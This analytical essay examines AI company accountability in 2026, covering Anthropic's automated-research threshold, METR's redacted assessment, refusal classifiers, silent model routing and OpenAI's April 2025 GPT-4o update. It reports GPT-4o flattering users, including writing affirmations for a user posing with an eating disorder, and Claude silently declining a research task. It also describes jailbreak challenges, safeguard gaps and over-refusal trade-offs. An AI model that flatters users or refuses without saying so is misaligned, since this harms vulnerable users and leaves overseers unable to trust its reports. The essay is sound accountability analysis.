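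The baseline for the ratio is hard to choose. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. But the policy requires Anthropic to compare recent progress with the fastest pace it ever sustained without significant help from AI. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in the late-2025 speedup. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year, better management and more staff raised this to 14, and it now rises by 19, then progress is 1.9 times as fast as the old pace but only about 1.4 times as fast as the best pace without AI. Whether 14 is the right baseline depends on whether Anthropic sustained it for three generations of models, and on when AI's help became "significant". A fixed period such as 2018 to 2024 avoided these questions, though it could become irrelevant as the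 industry changed.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

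If AI explains 80 percent of a rise in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, it contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 on its own. Under the policy, automation only has to be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of a doubling, to which other factors may also have contributed. Anthropic would still fall short if the policy required AI alone to double the pace. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's public assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

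Staff also estimated their own gains in informal emoji polls on Slack. Their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is close to Cotra's calculation but does little to confirm it independently, because employees were judging their own productivity.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its own estimate three months before METR published its findings. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which summarised the August risk report, AI assistance had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe that it had doubled the speed. Brinsa quotes the published wording as "not yet by a factor of 2".

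Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, which METR read. It put its central estimate just under 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator, meant to show acceleration early, implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

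METR was right about this. Reasonable analysts can get estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a range too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, which differ by 1.5 percent. Anthropic accurately reported its central estimate, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the company was safely below the threshold, when its staff thought it might have passed it.

The wording also hides a choice about who gets the benefit of the doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. These views are compatible, since it can be plausible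 that the models crossed the threshold even if it is unlikely.

Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold. Under the same rule, Anthropic would have crossed the research threshold in July. Instead, it seems to have asked whether it had more likely than not crossed that threshold. The policy doesn't settle which standard applies. Anthropic meets the threshold when it "determines" that it has, and the word "plausible" appears only in the clause on how much of the doubling is due to AI.

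One argument for the more lenient standard is that people would soon stop listening to a company that announced every plausible crossing. But the consequences of meeting this threshold turned out to be mild, so declaring it too early would have done Anthropic little harm. A late declaration would have left outsiders less time to react to what could be a rapid change.

### The prospectus and the system card

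Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and its prospectus changed twice in about two weeks. Zinner compared the versions and found that on 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later.

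On 10 November, in the second amendment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers and that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The system card covers only that model, while the prospectus covers the whole company and where its research is heading. If current models made progress 1.8 times as fast, and Anthropic expected the next generation to raise this to 2.3, no current model would have doubled the pace, but the expected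 doubling would be enough under the second route.

Counting expectations makes sense for this danger. Anthropic wrote in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", because test scores reflect research that it has already done. If it waited for those scores, its precautions would miss the next round of research. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check than measurements. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

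Anthropic disclosed this in its prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. American investors can sue over a prospectus that omits something important, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to keep the document up to date but no comparable reason to update the public. In Bovens's terms, investors and the courts are a forum that can impose consequences, but they consider whether the company misled buyers of its shares, not whether everyone else should accept the risk. Investors may even welcome news that a company's research is going twice as fast.

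In September, while METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down how fast it improves its models. By then, Anthropic estimated its own pace at nearly double. A company can want a slowdown that also binds its competitors, so his call wasn't necessarily hypocritical. But the public was being asked to support a response to the acceleration, and so had an interest in knowing how large it was.

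### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any such removals. METR said in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

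These omissions affect the parts of the policy that require the most judgment. Anthropic based its determination on expected progress, but the forecasts are secret. The policy also requires a judgment about whether the trend is likely to bring still more acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but readers can't see the analysis. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also missing. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

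Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, gave the same reason and argued that the details were commercially sensitive, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

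This argument deserves more weight in AI than in most industries. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing methods that speed it up makes the danger worse. But the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Because the same redactions serve both safety and profit, an outsider can't tell which motive decided a doubtful case. McCandlish isn't a neutral judge either. He and the chief executive approve the risk reports, and as a co-founder he has a stake in the company's success.

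The argument also applies better to methods than to results. A rival could copy Anthropic's training improvements if it learned how they were made, but it would not know how to achieve a factor of 2.3 just from learning that Anthropic expected one next year. In November, METR published the figure of 1.97 from the private August report. Anthropic could probably have published something similar in August, along with the level of confidence it required before declaring the threshold met.

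METR also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and capabilities work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR could question Anthropic and judge it publicly, which is most of what Bovens requires of a forum, but it couldn't compel an answer. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the remaining information.

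### After the threshold

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Under the current policy, once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to do ambitious research into protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or models. In addition, it plans to test Claude's behaviour systematically, improve its internal attempts to break its own safeguards, and write risk reports on the progress of all this work.

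Some of this work was well under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security research by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October it met its goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outside hackers it pays to do so, for which it had set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027. A threshold that arrives after the company has begun the work adds little, though one could also say that Anthropic anticipated it and prepared.

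The plans are also looser than the safeguards for biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite, describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" in the policy and can change them, although it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to reach it.

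Anthropic recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry at this threshold, but does not commit to them itself. A developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal its models or use them for a catastrophe. It should show the same for malicious insiders, with controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. It should also be suspicious of its own evidence, because by then AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may be able to manipulate it. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that parts of its work might become difficult for any group of people to understand and control.

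One firm requirement does depend on the threshold. If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer, who then comments on it publicly. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. On 10 November, Anthropic concluded that its rate of progress had crossed the threshold, but it had just said that its newest model had not. Under a literal reading of the definition, the 10 November conclusion therefore did not trigger the requirement.

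Anthropic may arrange a review anyway. Its plans for this threshold include outside review, and it showed METR the private August report without being required to. As of 10 November, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and it promised further reports.

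## Refusal settings and the classifiers behind them

Once a company decides that a model needs safeguards, it has to decide what the model won't do for ordinary users. Someone who asks how a toxin enters a cell, and gets a vague answer or none, can't easily tell why. The model may have learned in training to avoid the question, a classifier may have scored the question and blocked it, or the company may have routed it to a weaker model. Each of these depends on a refusal setting, and outsiders can see much more of the written guidance than of the classifiers or the routing.

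| Where the company sets refusals | What outsiders can see | What only the company can see |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidance and training | The guidance, if the company publishes it | The training data, and how far the model departs from the guidance |
| Classifier with a cut-off | The requests it blocks, and sometimes an average rate | The cut-off, and which traffic the classifier skips |
| Routing to another model | The general policy, and sometimes a notice | What triggers the switch, and often the switch itself |

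### Written guidance and training

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI trains them to respect its limits. Developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty, supporting people's own choices, and care.

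Few people would object to any of the five, but they often conflict. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, from August 2025, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to set off a firework display. The user could be planning a party or building a bomb. Answering respects the user's intent, and refusing reduces the chance of harm. OpenAI used to train its models mostly to choose between the two. With GPT-5 it began training them to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety limits, so a model can explain the principle and leave out the figures. This is more useful than a flat refusal, but it makes refusals harder to count. A user who gets a vague answer may not know whether the model held something back or didn't know the answer.

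The Spec also ranks its rules. Only OpenAI can override a root-level rule, a user can explicitly override a user-level rule, and context alone can override a guideline. The choice of level is therefore also a setting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the October text with the previous one and finds the absolute prohibitions and the chain of command essentially unchanged. But OpenAI moved one rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, from root level to user level. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or a reader what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

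Some of the reasons behind refusals have little to do with the user. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to people. Both are normal aims for a business, but a person whose question the model declines can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting the public or its own reputation. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it intended an earlier version to cover every reason for which a model should refuse, so a user could at least object that a refusal had no listed reason.

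OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a principled argument for the chain of command. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be ruling on a very wide range of moral questions. That is a fair reason to leave most decisions to users, but the root-level rules still involve moral judgment because OpenAI decides which choices users don't get to make.

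The published guidance can also differ from what the model does. OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude. Anthropic promises in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to publish the version it trained a model on within 90 days of deploying that model, so people may use a model for three months before they can read its guidance. Anthropic also used to check a sample of its training data against the constitution, but it stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that its other reviews had missed. That seems reasonable, but outsiders can't repeat the check.

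Even with the right guidance, no single person decides on a particular refusal. The people who wrote the training data, ranked the model's answers and drafted its principles all contributed, which makes it a case of many hands. Singhal points out that a flaw in the data, rankings or principles can reach every copy of the model at once, whereas in most institutions one person can catch another's mistake.

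Refusals that come from training can also escape the developer's notice. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave, so that they could study the problem. Claude improved existing methods but would not invent new ones, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered this only three days later, when someone read the notebook by hand. He has some sympathy for the refusal, since the task could have been misused, but wants Claude to refuse openly. An ordinary user would have no notebook to read and might never notice a hidden refusal.

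### Choosing a cut-off

A classifier works separately from the model it protects. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described one set of classifiers to read users' requests and another to read the model's answers. The second set would update its score as the model wrote, so it could stop a dangerous answer partway through. Slower classifiers would examine conversations afterwards. A model that takes little compute would scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a better one. Someone has to choose the score at which each classifier acts.

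Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and is choosing between two cut-offs. These numbers are invented.

| | Stricter cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 85 |
| Harmless requests refused | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of harmless requests refused | 0.5 percent | 0.05 percent |
| False refusals for each harmful request caught | about 526 | about 59 |

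The averages in the last row are the wrong figures for choosing between the two. Moving from the looser cut-off to the stricter one catches 10 more harmful requests and refuses 45,000 more harmless ones, so each extra catch costs

45,000 / 10 = 4,500 false refusals

Whether that is a good exchange is a matter of judgment. If a false refusal costs a user 10 cents' worth of time, each extra catch costs $450. That is cheap if a missed request might help someone start a pandemic, but far too expensive if it would produce an offensive joke. The 10 cents is also a judgment, because a curious student loses a minute while a biologist halfway through an analysis may lose a day.

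The classifier also offers less protection than its catch rate suggests, because people can try again. If every attempt had an independent chance of being caught, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once under the stricter cut-off and a 96 percent chance under the looser one. A company that wants to stop persistent people therefore has to look at accounts over time as well as single requests.

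Doing so reduces users' privacy. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a series of requests can reveal an attack even when no single request looks harmful. Some customers had preferred that it keep no data. Anthropic had made principles for data retention a public goal, and it finished an internal report in March 2026. In May it decided not to set a further goal, but promised to explain its thinking publicly. The retention period is another setting, and reducing false refusals doesn't determine how long it should be.

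### The published rates

Anthropic calls its classifiers Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to block. In its early 2025 paper of that name, it tested them with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get forbidden answers from a model. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Running the model also took 23.7 percent more computing power. An earlier prototype had held up well against human attackers but refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic had already given up some protection for convenience, or at least considered that trade-off.

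If the 0.38 points were exact, they would mean 38,000 extra refusals among the example's 10 million daily requests. People could also still get through, despite the low success rate of the machine-written attempts. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 researchers took part in more than 300,000 exchanges, and four teams shared $55,000 for breaking the defences. Only one of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any forbidden question. The others used a near-universal one or several separate methods.

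Anthropic described a successor in January 2026. Testers had spent 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak that worked consistently, according to Blockchain News (2026). Anthropic put the successor's refusal rate on ordinary traffic at 0.05 percent, the same as the looser cut-off in the example.

The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 may have come from a better classifier, rather than from Anthropic moving the cut-off and letting more harmful requests through. A better classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, so a company can catch more of the former and refuse fewer of the latter at once. It could also use the whole improvement to catch more harmful requests while keeping false refusals where they were, or to reduce false refusals while catching the same number of harmful requests. If a company publishes only the two new rates, readers can't tell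 what other combinations it could have chosen.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for Astra gives rates for particular kinds of request instead of for all traffic, and these rates are far higher. Defenders write demonstration attacks to check whether their own systems are vulnerable. Under ordinary access, Astra completed only 2.4 percent of requests for such attacks, so a security researcher without special access would have found it almost useless for this task.

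### Who bears the false refusals, and who is exempt

An average over all traffic hides this kind of concentration. Suppose that biologists make 20,000 of the example's 10 million requests and receive 4,000 of the 5,000 false refusals under the looser cut-off. The company can truthfully publish a false refusal rate of 0.05 percent while wrongly refusing one in five of the biologists' requests. A biologist deciding whether to rely on the model needs the rate within biology.

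The pattern is realistic, because classifiers detect the subjects that specialists work on. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Mythos 5 "draconian" and says they cover everything biological. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later loosened the biology safeguards on a public model in 2026. Anthropic may have judged that it had been too strict, or its classifiers may have become accurate enough to block less.

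Companies also exempt some users. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic said it would vet partners for trustworthiness and the benefits of their work, and adjust safeguards accordingly. It now lists classifier exemptions for trusted users among the key elements of its ASL-3 protections. Sometimes two products differ only in who can use them and what they refuse. rud.is reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with broader blocking, and Mythos 5 by invitation through Project Glasswing, its program for securing critical software. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue similarly changes how Astra handles requests for demonstration attacks from vetted defenders.

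Vetting can relax the trade-off that a cut-off imposes. If a company can reliably identify 1,000 professional biologists and exempt them, it spares them most of their false refusals without giving anyone else more access. But the company is then judging who a person is rather than what they ask. That suits employees of large hospitals and security firms, who can prove where they work. An amateur who finds software flaws at home, or a scientist at a little-known university, may ask the same questions but have much more trouble showing that they deserve an exemption. Mistakes also become more serious, because an error in vetting gives a dangerous person access to everything the exemption covers, whereas an error in scoring a request lets through one answer.

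### Silent routing

A company can also avoid refusing a request by sending it to a different model. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in a blog post that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to one of its slower reasoning models, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, explained on social media that the system switched models message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

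OpenAI had disclosed the policy before it took effect, but users could learn of a switch only if they already suspected one. This can be defended, because a notice that the system had detected distress could make a distressed person feel watched, and a reasoning model may well give them a better answer. But subscribers had paid to choose a model, and OpenAI rerouted messages from some people who were not in distress. Those people received an answer from a different model instead of a refusal they could complain about.

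In February 2026 OpenAI began to do something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cyber rating. When its systems flagged a request as possibly serving a cyberattack, they sent it to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. OpenAI told developers in its documentation that legitimate work could also be rerouted, and that affected users could apply for trusted access. It added notices of rerouting to its products in stages, so for a time some users had to work out from the logs or the quality of the answers that they were using a different model.

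OpenAI intended the first kind of routing to give users better help and the second to give them less. But neither works like a refusal, which a user can recognise and respond to by rephrasing the request, appealing or going to a competitor. A programmer who is rerouted to GPT-5.2 and receives weaker code may conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex is a poor model, or spend an afternoon looking for the fault in their own instructions. Mistaken rerouting also generates few complaints, so OpenAI has less evidence of how often its classifier is wrong.

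Telling users about every switch would give attackers some information about what the classifier detects. That is a reason not to explain the score, but a programmer only needs to know which model produced the answer. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec treats being truthful about what the model does as part of honesty. But routing happens outside the model, so a model can answer truthfully about itself while the user believes a different model is replying.

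### The eleven-month classifier gap

A cut-off has no effect on traffic that the classifier never scores. Anthropic introduced blocking classifiers for biological weapons with its first ASL-3 model in May 2025. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that until April 2026 these classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where people employed by outside vendors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had left the vetting of these people to the vendors, and it conceded that many of the vendors' checks would not have stopped even the less skilled attackers its policy covers.

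Under the stated setting, Claude would block dangerous biological requests unless Anthropic had decided to trust the user, but the actual setting also exempted another 50,000 people whom nobody at Anthropic had decided to trust. The error also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so there were no unusual numbers to prompt an investigation. The contractors were unlikely to report it either, because people complain when a model refuses something harmless, but someone who gets an answer has no reason to think a safeguard has failed. Companies therefore hear far more about cut-offs that are too strict than about ones that are too loose or missing, much as the Census Bureau heard mostly from people who wanted less noise.

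Anthropic's formal assessment missed the gap too. The company published its first risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off. It later admitted that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so it had to correct the report's rating for non-novel weapons.

To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations were about knowledge that could be used for good or harm.

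This is good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but the review also had a cut-off, because staff read only the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged. Their conclusion depends on how often Sonnet 5 missed something, which reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would help to estimate.

Anthropic also argued that most of the conversations were too short to matter, because someone developing a weapon would need help over weeks. Mowshowitz agrees that long use is more dangerous but doubts that short use is safe. If a capable group lacks only one thing, a single conversation could supply it. This disagreement affects classifiers in general, because a company that thinks only sustained help is dangerous can accept a lower catch rate on single requests.

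In April 2026 Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no theft of weights or customer data.

Anthropic disclosed both failures itself, about four months after ending them, and Mowshowitz credits it for publishing much that it could have kept quiet. Anthropic also concluded from the eleven-month gap that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. A published rate of false refusals or successful attacks can't reveal such problems, because it covers only the traffic that reached the classifier.

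### Replacing bounty hunters with an automated tester

Anthropic runs bug bounties that pay outsiders for reporting working methods of exploiting weaknesses in its classifiers. In 2026 it built an automated system to look for such weaknesses too. This is a handoff in Mulligan and Nissenbaum's sense, although so far the system supplements the outside testers without replacing them. Anthropic still lists bug bounties among its current protections.

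Anthropic aimed to develop a method that would outperform the combined contributions of hundreds of bounty participants. It explained when it set this goal that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could imitate, including large state-backed teams.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had succeeded. It compared its automated system's results with the best human submissions on eight questions about biological weapons, taken from bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. It did this for each of three generations of the classifiers that protect Claude, making 24 comparisons. The system won 23 and tied one. It took between 24 and 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months.

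This is a strong result, and the speed may matter more than the margin. A company that can attack a new classifier within two days can find and fix weaknesses before release, while a bounty often exposes them only after the public has begun to use the model. But the bounties had also made the classifiers look stronger than they were, because hundreds of people with a financial incentive had failed to find weaknesses as serious as those the automated system found. Attackers with a comparable system might find the same weaknesses.

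The 24 combinations measure something narrower than the goal. Suppose that on one question the bounty participants found five different weaknesses, and the machine found another that was worse than any of them. The machine would win that comparison, but a company that relied on the machine alone would leave the other five unrepaired. Anthropic separately judged that the machine's findings were more substantial in total, which was the test it had set itself. Anthropic also built the system, chose the questions and assessed the results. It has promised a longer account, which could show how much the two sets of findings overlapped.

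Describing the function as "find weaknesses in the classifiers" makes it look the same before and after the handoff, and leaves out what else outside testers do. When a bounty participant submits a claim, Anthropic has to accept it or explain why it won't pay. Someone outside the company then knows that the safeguard failed and may notice if it isn't repaired. An automated system submits its findings only to the company that runs it. The components and the engagement between them have therefore changed, even if the automated system finds more weaknesses. Bounty participants are still a weak forum in Bovens's sense, because the company writes the rules and participants can't impose consequences. The public challenge of February 2025 gave outsiders a little more, since anyone could learn that four teams had got through.

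People outside a company also notice things that nobody asked them to look for. Anthropic learned of the contractors' unauthorised access in April from an outside tip. A system that attacks the classifiers on eight set questions wouldn't have discovered this, because the contractors had reached a model with no classifiers running. The bounties used the same questions and probably wouldn't have discovered it either. The tip therefore supports having many outsiders with different interests more than it supports bounties.

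The comparison also left out the UK's AI Security Institute, which may be the best outside tester. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August report that the Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's methods were. The automated system may since have overtaken the Institute, but beating the bounty participants doesn't establish that. The Institute is also a government body, so the government can act on what it learns without waiting for Anthropic to publish it. If Anthropic eventually ends its bounties, it could preserve some of what they provided by letting the Institute choose new questions for the automated system and see the unedited results.

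## The April 2025 release of a flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Some of the company's testers had felt that something was off, but users in a trial liked the new version, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

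### How users' approval entered the training

In the last stage of training, OpenAI scored GPT-4o's answers with several reward signals, and the model became more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec, and whether users liked it. OpenAI chose how much each signal counted, so the signals' weights are settings.

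The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

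Changing the weights given to quality and users' approval can produce flattery. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and OpenAI scores an honest answer and a flattering one out of 10 on each measure.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total if approval counts for 20 percent | Total if approval counts for 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

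The flattering answer scores higher once the weight on approval exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percent. An engineer who raised that weight from 20 to 50 percent would have made the model more sycophantic without deciding that flattery was acceptable. OpenAI didn't give the real weights in either account.

### What each check showed

Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check, including an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. In another, which staff called a "vibe check", experienced model designers talked to the model and judged how it felt.

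| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |
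| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly "off" |

The safety result comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The safety tests could block a release, but they were mostly meant to stop people from using the model to hurt others. A sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

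OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few experts' unease. It released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. The testers couldn't point to a failed test, and letting a handful of employees overrule users' preferences would also have been a value judgment, one that many users might have found condescending.

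But the A/B test was a poor way to settle the question. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to decide whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattering people would have done well in the test. OpenAI also described the vibe checks as a way to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so a good A/B result was a weak reason to set the testers' doubts aside.

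An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Later in 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. Even if all of them disliked the new version, overall approval would fall by no more than 0.07 percentage points. Some might well approve of it, since a person with a delusion may be pleased to have it confirmed.

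### A metric in place of judgment

In the handoff model's terms, a metric had taken over part of what expert judgment did. The arrangement before this handoff is documented, so the analyst doesn't have to invent it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. This was controversial inside the company. People there had cared about whether a demonstration impressed them, and some asked why usage should matter. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

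The function still seems to be choosing the version that serves users best. The components changed, because much of the evidence now came from the clicks and return visits of a sample of users. The mode of action changed more. A tester who thinks a model is too eager to please can give examples and answer questions about them, but nobody can tell from a thumbs-up whether the user learned something or enjoyed a compliment. The likely triggers include scale, since a few testers can't represent the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and commercial pressure to keep those people coming back.

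The testers remained involved, so the handoff was only partial. But their engagement with the decision had changed, because OpenAI now weighed their impressions against the metrics and treated the metrics as stronger evidence.

### The withdrawal and the new release criteria

Users noticed the flattery almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

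OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On 2 May OpenAI announced new release criteria. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measure or testers' impressions. It would also add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

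These criteria would have let OpenAI block the April update but wouldn't clearly have required it to. OpenAI didn't specify how sycophantic a model must be to be blocked, how many testers must object, or who decides when testers and users disagree.

It is unclear whether behaviour problems have since stopped a release, partly because OpenAI could hold back a model for its personality without the public knowing. The nearest known case is the delay to Astra after the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI's stated concerns were security and cyber capability, not how the model behaves towards users.

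The criteria also cover new launches, but much of the sycophancy was in models that people already used. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff called the April version HH and the March version GG. Soon after HH's release, the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, but OpenAI still replaced HH with it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

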